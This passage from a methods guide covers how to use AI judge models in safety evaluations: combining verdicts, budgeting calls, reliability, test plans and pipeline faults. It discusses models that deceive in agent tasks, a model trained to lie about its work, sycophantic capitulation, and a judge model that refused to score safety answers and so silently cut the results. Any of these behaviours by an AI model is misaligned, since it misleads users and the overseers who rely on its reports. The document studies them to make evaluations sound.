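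The team revised 21 evaluators, each aimed at one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving away answers. It chose a judge model for each and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear and substantial failures counted. Sixteen of the evaluators also flagged an output only if the judge failed it in every one of three to five runs. Judging stopped as soon as one run passed the output, so most outputs still needed only about one call.

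On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 (0.6%) to 43 (49%). This is a real improvement, but its size is uncertain because the team had tuned the evaluators on these same cases, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand.

Unanimity probably accounts for only part of the gain. When Rohlfs and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and increased the number of runs from one to three for three of the evaluators, flags fell by about 40%. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of outputs at random, two further runs would both repeat a false flag only once in 2,500 times (0.02²). Most of the flags remained, so the judge was mostly repeating the same mistakes. Five of the 21 evaluators use a single run, including one for reading level, which went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.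 The team considers the rubric changes the main cause of the improvement.

### What severe test cases say about subtler failures

To check that the evaluators still caught serious problems, the team built 570 synthetic examples of egregious failures, between 12 and 79 per evaluator. The revised evaluators caught all of them, whereas the weakest evaluator had caught 73.3% before the changes. The smaller sets leave a lot of uncertainty, since catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%.

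The set says very little about subtler failures. The team discarded borderline cases and kept only those that several model judges had also recognised as failures, so high scores were likely from the start. Requiring several runs to agree also costs much more sensitivity on subtle cases than on blatant ones. If each run independently flags a failure with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* runs flag it is *p*^*k*:

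| Chance that one run flags the failure | All three runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (blatant) | 97% | 95% |
| 60% (subtle) | 22% | 8% |

An evaluator could therefore catch nearly every egregious failure and still miss 92% of the subtle ones. The new rubrics add to this risk because many of them require the judge to pass anything that is a matter of judgment.

The system records outputs on which the runs disagreed, but this record is incomplete because the judge stops at the first passing verdict. A failure that each run flags 60% of the time has a 40% chance of passing on the first run, and the record then doesn't show whether later runs would have flagged it. To measure what the rule misses, an evaluator would need to complete every run on a set of subtle failures labelled by humans.

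Rohlfs and colleagues chose this trade-off because analysts' time was scarce and other safeguards protect students in real time. They advise against using the rule for frontline moderation.

### Averages and corrupted judges

Score averages have a different weakness. A judge may return unreadable output that the software records as zero, or a parsing error may turn a 3 into 3,000. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, proved that a single judge of this kind can shift the mean by any amount, however large the panel. For one faulty judge among *N* otherwise unbiased ones,

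average shift in the mean = share of faulty scores × (average faulty score − true score) ÷ *N*

Adding judges reduces the effect of one faulty score on the mean, but a proportionally larger error cancels the benefit. If two judges give the correct score of 3 and a third returns 3,000, the mean is 1,002 and the median is still 3.

One judge can shift the mean score without limit only if the software accepts scores outside the scale, so a simple range check prevents the worst errors. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of three judges can still move the mean by up to 3.3 points, which is enough to change a verdict.

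RoPoLL replaces the mean with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median. The two can differ when judges score several qualities at once. For example, a judge's scores of 0 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness may not be unusual separately, but the pair can be far from the other judges' pairs.

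Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 open-weight judges by replacing some of their scores with faulty ones. They used panels of three:

- When 30% of the judges' score sets consisted of random extremes within the scale, the typical error of one panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean.
- When the faulty scores were all zeros, the two methods differed much less.
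- With no added faults, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's. The mean was also slightly better when the added errors were random and unbiased.
- When 40% of the score sets were wildly out of range, the error on a scale from 0 to 4 was about 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with the geometric median.

The last result's error of 9.2 is too large to be useful on a scale of that size. With 40% of the score sets corrupted, at least two of the three judges are faulty about 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). No robust average is reliable when half or more of the judges are corrupted.

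Judges also produced unreadable output when no faults were deliberately introduced. This affected 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and the smallest judge failed on 33% of the cases in one test. If a high score means danger, recording unreadable output as zero can hide a failure. It is better to rerun the judge or mark the score as missing than to rely on a robust average to limit the zero's effect.

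A robust average also can't correct mistakes that most judges share. Suppose a subtle deception deserves a 9, but two of three judges overlook it and give it a 2. The median is 2, which discards the only correct score. The mean is 4.3, which is closer but still too low to flag. Shared mistakes are likely in practice, since the errors in Acharya and colleagues' data overlapped enough to make three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones. The researchers have not yet tested the method at scale on naturally occurring faults.

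### Sending disagreements to a person

Human review seems an obvious remedy when judges disagree. In the three-judge example with independent errors, the judges disagree on 48 failures and 1,411 acceptable transcripts. If a person reads all 1,459 without making a mistake, the number of failures caught rises to 99, with one false flag.

With half of the verdicts copied, the person reads only 729 transcripts, but the final result includes 248 false flags and misses 10 failures. The judges agreed on all of these transcripts, so the person did not read them. Reading the 314 transcripts that every judge flagged would remove the false flags. Finding the missed failures would require sampling the transcripts that every judge passed.

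In Afrasyab's data, the stricter of two clinicians rejected 24 of the 50 replies. The four judges had unanimously rejected six of these, disagreed on ten, and unanimously approved eight. Reviewing only the disagreements would therefore have missed a third of the failures. The other clinician rejected 15 replies, and the judges had unanimously approved about five of them, also about a third.

The two clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the replies, so difficult cases may need a second reviewer.

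Passing doubtful cases to another model is cheaper but less useful. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, a fast classifier that gives a confidence level with each verdict. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable confidence thresholds. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

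### Matching the rule to the purpose

When searching for rare, severe failures, the "any" rule is usually best, provided that people read every flagged transcript. In the example with independent errors, moving from one judge to three means reading 936 more transcripts to find 19 more failures. That is about 49 transcripts per additional failure, compared with about seven per failure with a single judge. If the judge's misses are random, running more test cases with one judge therefore takes less reading per failure found. Extra judges are worth the effort when they catch a kind of failure that the first one tends to miss. If there are too many flagged transcripts to read, people can start with those that several judges flagged.

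**Estimating a failure rate.** None of the rules gives the right rate by itself. The true rate in the example is 1%, but a panel with independent errors flags 15.1% of transcripts under "any", 1.6% under majority and 0.5% under unanimity. With half of the verdicts copied, it flags 10.4%, 3.7% and 3.1%. Majority is a sensible default because it has the highest J of the three rules in both cases. The evaluator should then measure the error rates of the panel's combined verdict on human-labelled transcripts, as for a single judge, and use them to correct the flagged rate.

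The choice of rule can also make a safety method look better than it is. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared several rules on the same votes from three judges. In the smallest models, the method appeared to restore more safety when one judge's vote was enough to count a response as desirable than when a majority was required.

**Deciding on a release.** A flag should lead to an investigation, not automatically block the model. Even a model that never failed would receive about 73 majority flags in 10,000 transcripts if the judges' errors were independent. If a flag required all the judges to agree, the model would still have a 71% chance of receiving at least one. For severe failures, one judge's objection should be enough to send a transcript to a human reviewer, and a confirmed failure can count against release.

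If reviewers confirm no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate depends on the sensitivity of the rule for combining verdicts. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 transcripts without a confirmed failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.03% if the panel catches 99% of failures, but up to 0.06% if it catches 51%. These limits apply only if the panel is as sensitive to subtle failures as to those used to validate it.

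*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, warns that its evaluator is much more likely to call a safe response unsafe than the reverse, and that the margin of error can span several grades. If a developer requires a minimum grade for release and a model falls just short, people should check a sample of the responses flagged as unsafe before the developer treats the result as a failure.

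## Dividing a fixed budget among test cases, repeats and judges

An evaluator with a budget of 10,000 judge calls can use them for more test cases, repeated outputs for each case, or more judges per output. The best split depends on what makes the scores vary, and on whether the aim is to rank models, estimate a failure rate or find failures.

### Where the variation in scores comes from

| Source of variation | Effect on a comparison between models | What reduces it |
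|---|---|---|
| Some test cases are harder for every model | Cancels if all models face the same cases | – |
| A model does unusually well or badly on particular cases (*model-by-case*) | Adds noise | More cases |
| A model answers the same prompt differently each time | Adds noise | More outputs, from new or old cases |
| Some judges are stricter with every model | Cancels if the same judges score all models | – |
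| A judge favours particular models (*model-by-judge*) | Shifts the result | Only more judges |

Zhu and colleagues published scores that illustrate the last two rows. On a scale from 1 to 10, Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers an average of 9.88 and GPT-5.2's answers 9.71. GPT-5.2 gave Gemini's answers 8.20 and its own 8.67. Gemini scored both models at least a point higher than GPT-5.2 did, and that shared leniency doesn't affect the comparison between them. But Gemini leads by 0.17 when it is the judge and trails by 0.47 when GPT-5.2 is, and asking more questions won't settle which judge is right.

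Test-case difficulty and judge strictness cancel out only when the evaluator compares models. A strict judge raises the measured failure rate of every model, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the failure rate itself needs more judges or a correction based on human labels.

### The reliability ceiling

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured these sources of variation on sets of general questions. The study tested 14 models, each with three prompt configurations, making 42 systems in total. Nine judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Six of the judges were current models from two developers. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the six, served by a different provider.

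If every judge scores one output per case, the noise in a comparison is

error variance = model-by-case variance ÷ cases + model-by-judge variance ÷ judges + remaining variance ÷ (cases × judges)

and

reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + error variance)

where model variance measures how much the models really differ. Reliability is 1 if a new set of cases and judges would reproduce the differences exactly, and 0 if the differences are pure noise. With one judge and ever more cases, the first and third terms of the error variance shrink to zero, but the second stays the same. The highest reliability that one judge can reach is therefore

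reliability ceiling = model variance ÷ (model variance + model-by-judge variance)

For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on general tasks, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.8. Anand's figures imply a model variance of 0.044, a model-by-case variance of 0.286, a model-by-judge variance of about 0.029 and a remaining variance of about 0.37. Putting these into the formulas gives:

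| Cases | Judges | Judge calls per system | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 25 | 750 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 0.81 |

Adding a second judge helps slightly more here than adding 270 questions. But Anand's advice to spend on judges before cases holds only up to a point, because a small set of cases also imposes a ceiling. Even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.82 with 30 questions, so reaching 0.80 takes 25 judges, compared with five when all 80 questions are used.

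The ceiling also depends heavily on which judges the evaluator would consider using:

| Test cases | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Screened by Anand | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Few evaluators would choose a judge they knew was weak, so the right-hand column is more useful. Scoring instructions also matter. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions, the ceiling for a fixed set of eight judges rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Better instructions are therefore worth trying before adding judges.

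A high ceiling doesn't necessarily mean that the judges are good, because the ratio also rises when the models differ more. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed this problem with another reliability measure. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the responses differed in quality. Anand's 42 systems range from 2024 models to current ones, and some differ only in their prompt. When Anand compared the 14 models instead of the 42 systems, MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

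The smallest detectable difference avoids this problem because it leaves out the model variance:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

With one judge and 30 MT-Bench questions, this is 0.63 points on a 0-to-5 scale. It falls to 0.54 with 80 questions and would still be about 0.47 with unlimited questions.

### Choosing between two answers

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. In Anand's test of this *pairwise* method, four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it beats another answer.

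A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Evaluators can balance this effect by judging each pair of answers in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. Small tests are still imprecise. With 30 questions, one judge and both orders, two systems' win rates had to differ by about 19 percentage points for the test to detect a difference.

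Judges may also agree on a preference for the wrong reason. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that judges favor but that don't improve an answer. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. The apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests misled safety judges in a similar way.

Pairwise judging has a more basic limitation for safety work, since the safer of two responses may still contain instructions for a weapon. Pairwise comparisons can help rank models on a matter of degree, such as how manipulative they are, but an evaluator who needs a failure rate has to judge each transcript separately.

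### Keeping the test cases that separate models

A test case on which all models do equally well adds nothing to their ranking. Anand therefore screened 71 candidate prompts, many of which contained a false premise or several conflicting constraints. Five systems answered them, and GPT-4.1, which was not on the panel, scored each answer twice. Anand kept the 38 prompts on which the systems' scores varied most and used 30 of them in the main study. The model variance on these prompts was 0.456, about ten times that of MT-Bench. The model-by-case variance also rose, from 0.286 to 0.474, because prompts that separate models don't all put them in the same order.

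The gain over MT-Bench was even larger with judges from Anthropic than with judges from OpenAI, so the choice of prompts did not just reflect GPT-4.1's preferences. But when Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell from 16.6% to 1.9% of the total variance. On Arena-Hard, which Anand had not screened, they still made up 15.7%. Screening should therefore use models about as capable as the ones under test.

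Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied a similar idea to six safety benchmarks. They estimated how difficult each case was and how sharply it separated safer models from less safe ones. The value of a case for placing a particular model is then

information = sharpness² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the model's chance of responding safely. Choosing the most informative cases for each model reproduced the full ranking closely (a rank correlation above 0.9) with at least 80% fewer cases on every benchmark where this was possible. On AIR-Bench 2024, the saving reached 99.9%, which leaves about six of the 5,694 prompts.

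This method works very well for ranking models but poorly for finding rare failures. If two cases are equally sharp, one that a model fails half the time carries about 25 times as much information as one that it fails 1% of the time (0.25 against 0.0099). For the fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues also dropped cases whose results hardly varied. Given how many models they used, this removes only cases on which all the models behaved alike. But a case that every model fails may be the evaluation's most serious finding, and a case that every past model passed may be the first to reveal a problem in the next model. Evaluators should use a screened set for rankings and keep the full set for finding failures.

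### Three ways to assign judges

Zhu and colleagues asked how to use a panel without paying for every judge to read every output. Suppose the panel has five judges and the budget allows five judge calls for each scenario. They compared three allocations:

- **All judges on each output.** The model produces one output, and all five judges score it.
- **One random judge.** The model produces five outputs, and a randomly chosen judge scores each.
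- **Round-robin.** The model produces five outputs, and each judge scores one of them.

They call the round-robin version CyclicJudge. With *n* scenarios, *B* judge calls per scenario and *K* judges, the variances of a model's average score are

all judges: (*K* × output variance + residual variance) ÷ *nB*

random judge: (output variance + judge variance + residual variance) ÷ *nB*

round-robin: (output variance + residual variance) ÷ *nB*

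The first allocation produces only a fifth as many outputs, so the variation between outputs counts five times as much. With random assignment, a lenient judge may happen to score more outputs than a strict one, which adds variance from the differences between judges. Round-robin assignment avoids both problems.

For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the output variance was 0.266, the judge variance 0.947 and the residual variance 1.486. With 80 scenarios and five calls each, *nB* is 400.

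| Allocation | Calculation | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | (5 × 0.266 + 1.486) ÷ 400 | 0.0070 | 0.084 |
| Random judge | (0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486) ÷ 400 | 0.0067 | 0.082 |
| Round-robin | (0.266 + 1.486) ÷ 400 | 0.0044 | 0.066 |
| One judge for everything | 0.947 + (0.266 + 1.486) ÷ 400 | 0.951 | 0.98 |

The last row is far worse because the chosen judge's offset never averages out. But part of that offset is the judge's general strictness, which would cancel in a comparison between models.

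Rankings became more stable too. Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 subsamples with five calls per scenario. The top model differed from the full panel's winner in 51.3% of subsamples with a single judge, 32.8% with random judges, 27.2% with all judges on each output and 20.0% with round-robin. With 50 calls per scenario, the round-robin figure fell to 0.2%, but the single-judge figure stayed at about 50%.

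Some of these changes matter little, because the panel's top two models were only 0.03 points apart on a ten-point scale. Round-robin's advantage over the other panel methods also depends on the test. On conversations with simulated mental health patients, using a single judge changed which model ranked first in 20% of subsamples, while none of the three panel methods did so with five calls per scenario.

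The formulas leave out the variance between scenarios. For Qwen, this adds 1.530 ÷ 80, or 0.019, to the variance of every allocation, which is more than four times the variance the formulas give for round-robin. If an evaluator wants to generalise beyond these 80 scenarios, round-robin therefore reduces the total variance by only about 9% compared with random judges. Adding new scenarios helps much more. With 400 outputs in total, one output from each of 400 scenarios would give a variance of 0.008, compared with 0.023 for five outputs from each of 80.

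The budget must also cover producing the outputs. Round-robin uses the same number of judge calls as the first allocation but five times as many outputs. By Qwen's figures, having all judges read each output gives better value once an output costs more than about 0.9 times as much as a judge call. Outputs from long agent runs in safety tests may well cost more than that. However, extra outputs offer more chances to see a rare failure, unlike extra judges on the same output.

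### When to repeat a judge call

Judges can also give the same output different scores on repeated calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in their scores was noise of this kind. Adding test cases averages out this noise too, so repeated calls are rarely the best use of money when comparing models. For every budget Anand examined, the best design called each judge once per output.

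Repeats are more useful when individual scores matter, for example when an evaluator is choosing transcripts for people to read. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, recommend dividing judge calls among responses in proportion to the variance of their scores. If two responses have variances of 4 and 1, ten calls should be split eight to two. Their method estimates the variances as it goes and needed roughly half as many calls as the nearest practical alternative for the same worst-case error. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. Both methods reduce random noise but can't correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake.

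### Repeatable results can still be wrong

These results are compatible with Kohli's finding that nine judges provided only about two judges' worth of information and rarely beat the best single judge. Kohli measured whether verdicts matched human labels, while Anand and Zhu and colleagues mainly measured whether other judges would reproduce the same ranking or scores. A panel can make results more reproducible across judges without making them more accurate.

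In the earlier example with Models A and B, the judge flagged the worse model less often because it caught a smaller share of that model's failures. If every judge has the same weakness, every repeat will give the same wrong ranking. Round-robin assignment doesn't help, because it removes only the differences between judges. Zhu and colleagues say that any bias the judges share remains in the panel's average.

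Anand found a similar gap on expert-rated news summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the largest design. The judges identified the experts' top three systems only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 18.8% by chance.

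Judges can share a bias even when their scores agree well with human scores. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three judges that all gave longer answers higher scores than people did. The panel's reliability was 0.93 and its correlation with human scores was 0.88. The bias showed up only in a direct test of whether the gap between the judges' scores and human scores grew with answer length.

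Making a judge more consistent can also hide its dependence on the prompt. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A Qwen judge then repeated its verdicts much more reliably, but the variation between differently worded prompts rose almost fivefold.

Averaging sometimes brings judges' verdicts closer to human ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers. Averaging scores from three judges and five prompt wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. Averaging pairwise verdicts instead of scores raised agreement by only 1.3 points. This fits the earlier finding that panels usually beat the average single judge, though not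 necessarily the best one.

### Why rare failures need different numbers

Anand's questions test general quality, and Zhu and colleagues used general questions and clinical conversations. Almost every score in these tests gives information about the model. A safety probe may need far more cases, because almost every transcript may pass.

Suppose models' true failure rates average about 1.5% and differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, while favouritism by judges shifts the flagged rates by 0.2 points. In squared percentage points, the model variance is 0.25 and the model-by-judge variance is 0.04, so the ceiling is 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86. But a yes-or-no result with a 1.5% rate has a variance of 1.5 × 98.5, or about 148, per case. If flags fall independently, a single judge gives these reliabilities:

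| Cases per model | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 |

On MT-Bench, one judge was already close to the nine-judge ceiling with 300 questions, whereas here the judge becomes the main limitation only after thousands of cases. But the assumed 0.2 points could be far too low. If one judge's false-positive rate is 2 points higher on one model than on another, that gap alone would exceed most of the real differences.

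Before applying the published figures to a safety probe, an evaluator would have to measure:

- how much failure rates differ between the models under test
- whether failures occur across many cases or only a few
- each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each model
- how often the judges miss the same failures

The third measurement also determines whether round-robin is suitable. If three judges catch 90%, 50% and 40% of failures, rotating among them catches 60% on average, while using only the first catches 90%. Rotation treats the models under test equally, but it sends two thirds of the failures to judges that will miss about half of them.

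Messing provides the closest evidence from safety verdicts. Three judges assessed 141 responses from the AILuminate benchmark, about 94% of which were safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Using fewer cases and more judges, on the same budget as the original design, would cut the standard error by only 9%. Messing did not measure whether judges favoured particular models, so these figures apply to estimating a failure rate rather than to ranking models.

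Repeated outputs are also more valuable in a search for failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two models each of the 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts, first five times and then 150 times.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 repeats | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 repeats | 7.54% | 0.63% |
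| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 repeats | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 repeats | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra repeats added almost nothing to the estimate of the failure rate, but they revealed hundreds of prompts that could cause a failure. Some of these may be false positives, since 150 responses give the judge many chances to make a mistake. In a check of 200 responses, one of the researchers confirmed only 81% of the judge's failure verdicts.

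Evaluators can concentrate repeats on the prompts most likely to fail instead of running every prompt 150 times. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small model on the first five results to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked most likely to fail included 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma. Choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also relies on failures being clustered. It uses importance sampling, which concentrates sampling on the inputs most likely to fail and then reweights the results to recover the overall failure rate.

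### A pilot run

Since these variances differ so much between tests, an evaluator should measure them on a small scale before spending the main budget.

1. **Run a small crossed design.** Four models, 40 cases, two outputs per case and three judges require 320 outputs and 960 judge calls. Every judge scores the same outputs, with fresh calls rather than cached replies. If the failure is rare, the pilot needs some cases or known-fault models that produce it often, because a 1% failure rate would yield only about three failures in 320 outputs.

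2. **Estimate the variances.** Standard statistical software can fit all the components at once, but a table of average scores is enough for a rough ceiling. For each model and judge, the expected score is the model's average plus the judge's average minus the overall average. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores, Qwen's expected score from itself is 7.13 + 7.96 − 8.22 = 6.87, but it gave itself 8.02, which leaves 1.15. Squaring the 25 leftovers for all five models and judges, adding them up and dividing by (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) gives a model-by-judge variance of about 0.33. The variance of the models' averages is 0.50, from which the evaluator subtracts 0.33 ÷ 5 to get a model variance of about 0.43. The ceiling is then 0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.33), or about 0.57.

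3. **Allow for a large margin of error.** Three judges say little about how much judges vary in general. In Kishore's simulated example, the 95% interval for the variance in strictness ran from 0.02 to 4.1. The pilot can still identify the largest source of noise. Messing found that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a run eight times its size.

4. **Choose the number of judges.** If every judge scores every output and each case has one output, the error variance is lowest when

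   judges = √(judge calls per model × model-by-judge variance ÷ model-by-case variance)

For MT-Bench with 120 calls, the best number of judges is √(120 × 0.029 ÷ 0.286), or about 3.5. In Anand's search, the best design was four judges and 30 questions. In the example with rare failures, a second judge is worth adding only if the budget exceeds about 7,400 calls per model.

5. **Choose how to assign them.** Round-robin is the better choice if outputs are cheap and the judges are about equally accurate. If outputs are expensive, it is better to have several judges read each one. If one judge is clearly more accurate than the rest on every model, that judge should read everything.

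6. **Set aside money for human labels.** The pilot measures disagreement between judges, so it can't reveal mistakes that they all make. People should label some of the pilot's transcripts, including ones that every judge passed, before the evaluator commits to the full run.

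## Writing the test plan, running it and reporting it

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare five models from three developers on four risks. The plan below is an illustration, and another evaluator could reasonably choose differently. It assumes the evaluator has helpful-only versions of all five models and good judges from other developers.

| | Dangerous knowledge | Compliance with harmful requests | Deception in agent tasks | Sycophancy |
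|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model variant | Helpful-only version, because refusals would hide what the model knows | Release model without outer filters, because the question is what the model itself agrees to do | Release model with its usual tools and reasoning setting, because both can change its behaviour | Release model with its default system prompt, because most users get that |
| Known-fault model and baseline | A model with the reference answers in its system prompt, and the same model without them; the first should score near the top | The helpful-only and release versions of one model, because they differ mainly in refusal training | A model trained to lie about its work, and a copy trained on honest examples, because extra training alone can change behaviour | A model with a system prompt telling it to defer to users, and the same model without it; this is cheap and easy to confirm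 |
| Auditor | None; fixed questions give every model the same test | None; fixed requests, some with jailbreaks, do the same | One unrelated model plays the user throughout, because its replies must fit what the agent does | None; four scripted objections, because models give way to different kinds of pressure |
| Judge or panel | One judge with the reference answers, because it mostly compares answers with a key | One unrelated judge, so that all models face the same standard | Three judges who all read every transcript, because each may notice lies that the others miss | One judge with the correct answer, because it only has to identify the model's final answer |
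| Combination rule | None; one verdict per answer is enough | None, but a second judge rescores 200 random responses to see whether the ranking changes | Any flag sends the transcript to a person, because missing a lie is worse than some extra reading | None; the single verdict has three categories, because dropping a right answer differs from adopting a wrong one |
| Human-labelled sample | Experts grade 20 answers per model, because others can't tell whether technical answers are right | 100 responses per model, flagged and unflagged, because the judge's errors may differ between models | Every flagged transcript and 40 per model that all judges passed, because judges can share misses | 40 answers per model, because the verdicts are easy to check and large errors will show up quickly |

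Even a helpful-only model may refuse some questions, so the plan should specify how to count refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested hacking agents and, on one of its benchmarks, counted runs that ended in a refusal as failures. For the knowledge probe, it is better to report a range, as OpenAI did for Astra.

The sycophancy probe follows the trivia test in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), in which a scripted user objected to each answer and the model then answered again. When the user asked whether the model was sure, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 49.7% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 37.8%. When the user said the answer was upsetting, Qwen switched in 37.7% of cases and Llama in 52.4%. A probe with only one of these objections could therefore have ranked either model as more sycophantic, depending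 on which one it used.

A judge model is worth using even in this simple test. Searching the final answer for the correct words made the rate at which the models gave in look 18 points too low for Qwen and 24 points too low for Llama, because an answer such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct word, "Mars".

Official guidance covers only part of such a plan. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. But it mainly concerns tests of ability and excludes red teaming, agent tests and tests of how models tend to behave, so it properly covers only the first of these four probes.

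### Counting the calls

With 200 cases for each of the five models, the deception probe produces 1,000 transcripts. Judging them takes 1,000 calls with either one judge or three judges in round-robin assignment, and 3,000 calls with three crossed judges, who each read every transcript.

If each conversation lasts ten turns, the models under test need another 10,000 calls and the auditor needs about as many. Going from one judge to three then raises the total from about 21,000 calls to 23,000, an increase of less than 10%. In the compliance probe, where each model gives a single reply, the same change would double the total from 2,000 calls to 4,000. This is one reason the plan uses three judges only for deception.

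The known-fault check adds 50 runs on the faulty model and 50 on its baseline, which require another 300 judge calls. People's time is probably the largest cost. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable transcripts and their errors are independent, the "any" rule produces about 140 false flags. Reviewers must read these as well as the 200 transcripts that all judges passed. At ten minutes each, these roughly 340 transcripts take about 57 hours.

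Even then, 200 cases per model is a small sample. If reviewers confirm no lies from a model, its true rate of lying could still be as high as about 1.5% by the 3/*n* rule, and higher if the panel misses some lies.

### Faults that produce no error message

Anand repeated each judge call to measure random variation, but the calls went through a gateway, a service that passes requests to the model providers. The gateway returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand found the problem because the logs recorded an identifier for every response.

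Cached replies can also change verdicts. In the earlier example, a single run flags a subtle failure 60% of the time, so three fresh runs all flag it only 22% of the time. If the second and third replies are copies of the first, all three runs flag it 60% of the time.

Caching lets an evaluator resume an interrupted run without paying for the same replies twice, and Meridian Labs added it to Petri as an option for every model role. When the auditor rewinds a conversation and tries another branch, Petri stores each branch's replies separately, so the new branch doesn't reuse the old answer. An evaluator who wants independent repeats should still check that the cache is off or treats each repeat as new.

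A second fault in Anand's study affected judges that reason before they answer. The token limit, which caps the length of a reply, left room for a score but not for the reasoning, so some judges returned nothing. This effectively removed a judge from the panel, although the plan still included it. In a later test with longer prompts, one judge returned so many empty replies that Anand dropped it, along with 12 of the 50 test questions.

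The software that reads the verdicts can fail too. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first run, the judge apparently gave 190 verdicts of "correct", ten of "retracted" and none of "incorrect". The researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts, so they knew there had to be some "incorrect" verdicts. Their software had searched each verdict for the word "correct" and found it inside "incorrect". Because they had saved the transcripts, they could fix the mistake in minutes with about 1,000 new judge calls per model, instead of repeating hours of testing.

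A trial run on ten or twenty transcripts with known verdicts would catch most of these faults. The evaluator should save the judges' raw replies, count how often each judge gives each type of verdict, and investigate any type that never occurs.

### Judges that refuse and accounts that close

A judge model may refuse to score safety transcripts because they contain material that models learn to avoid. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) used Claude to judge answers in Portuguese, and Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. The provider's system returned these refusals as ordinary successful replies, so no error appeared and the safety average covered only four questions. The same problem had gone unnoticed in eight earlier sets of results from the project.

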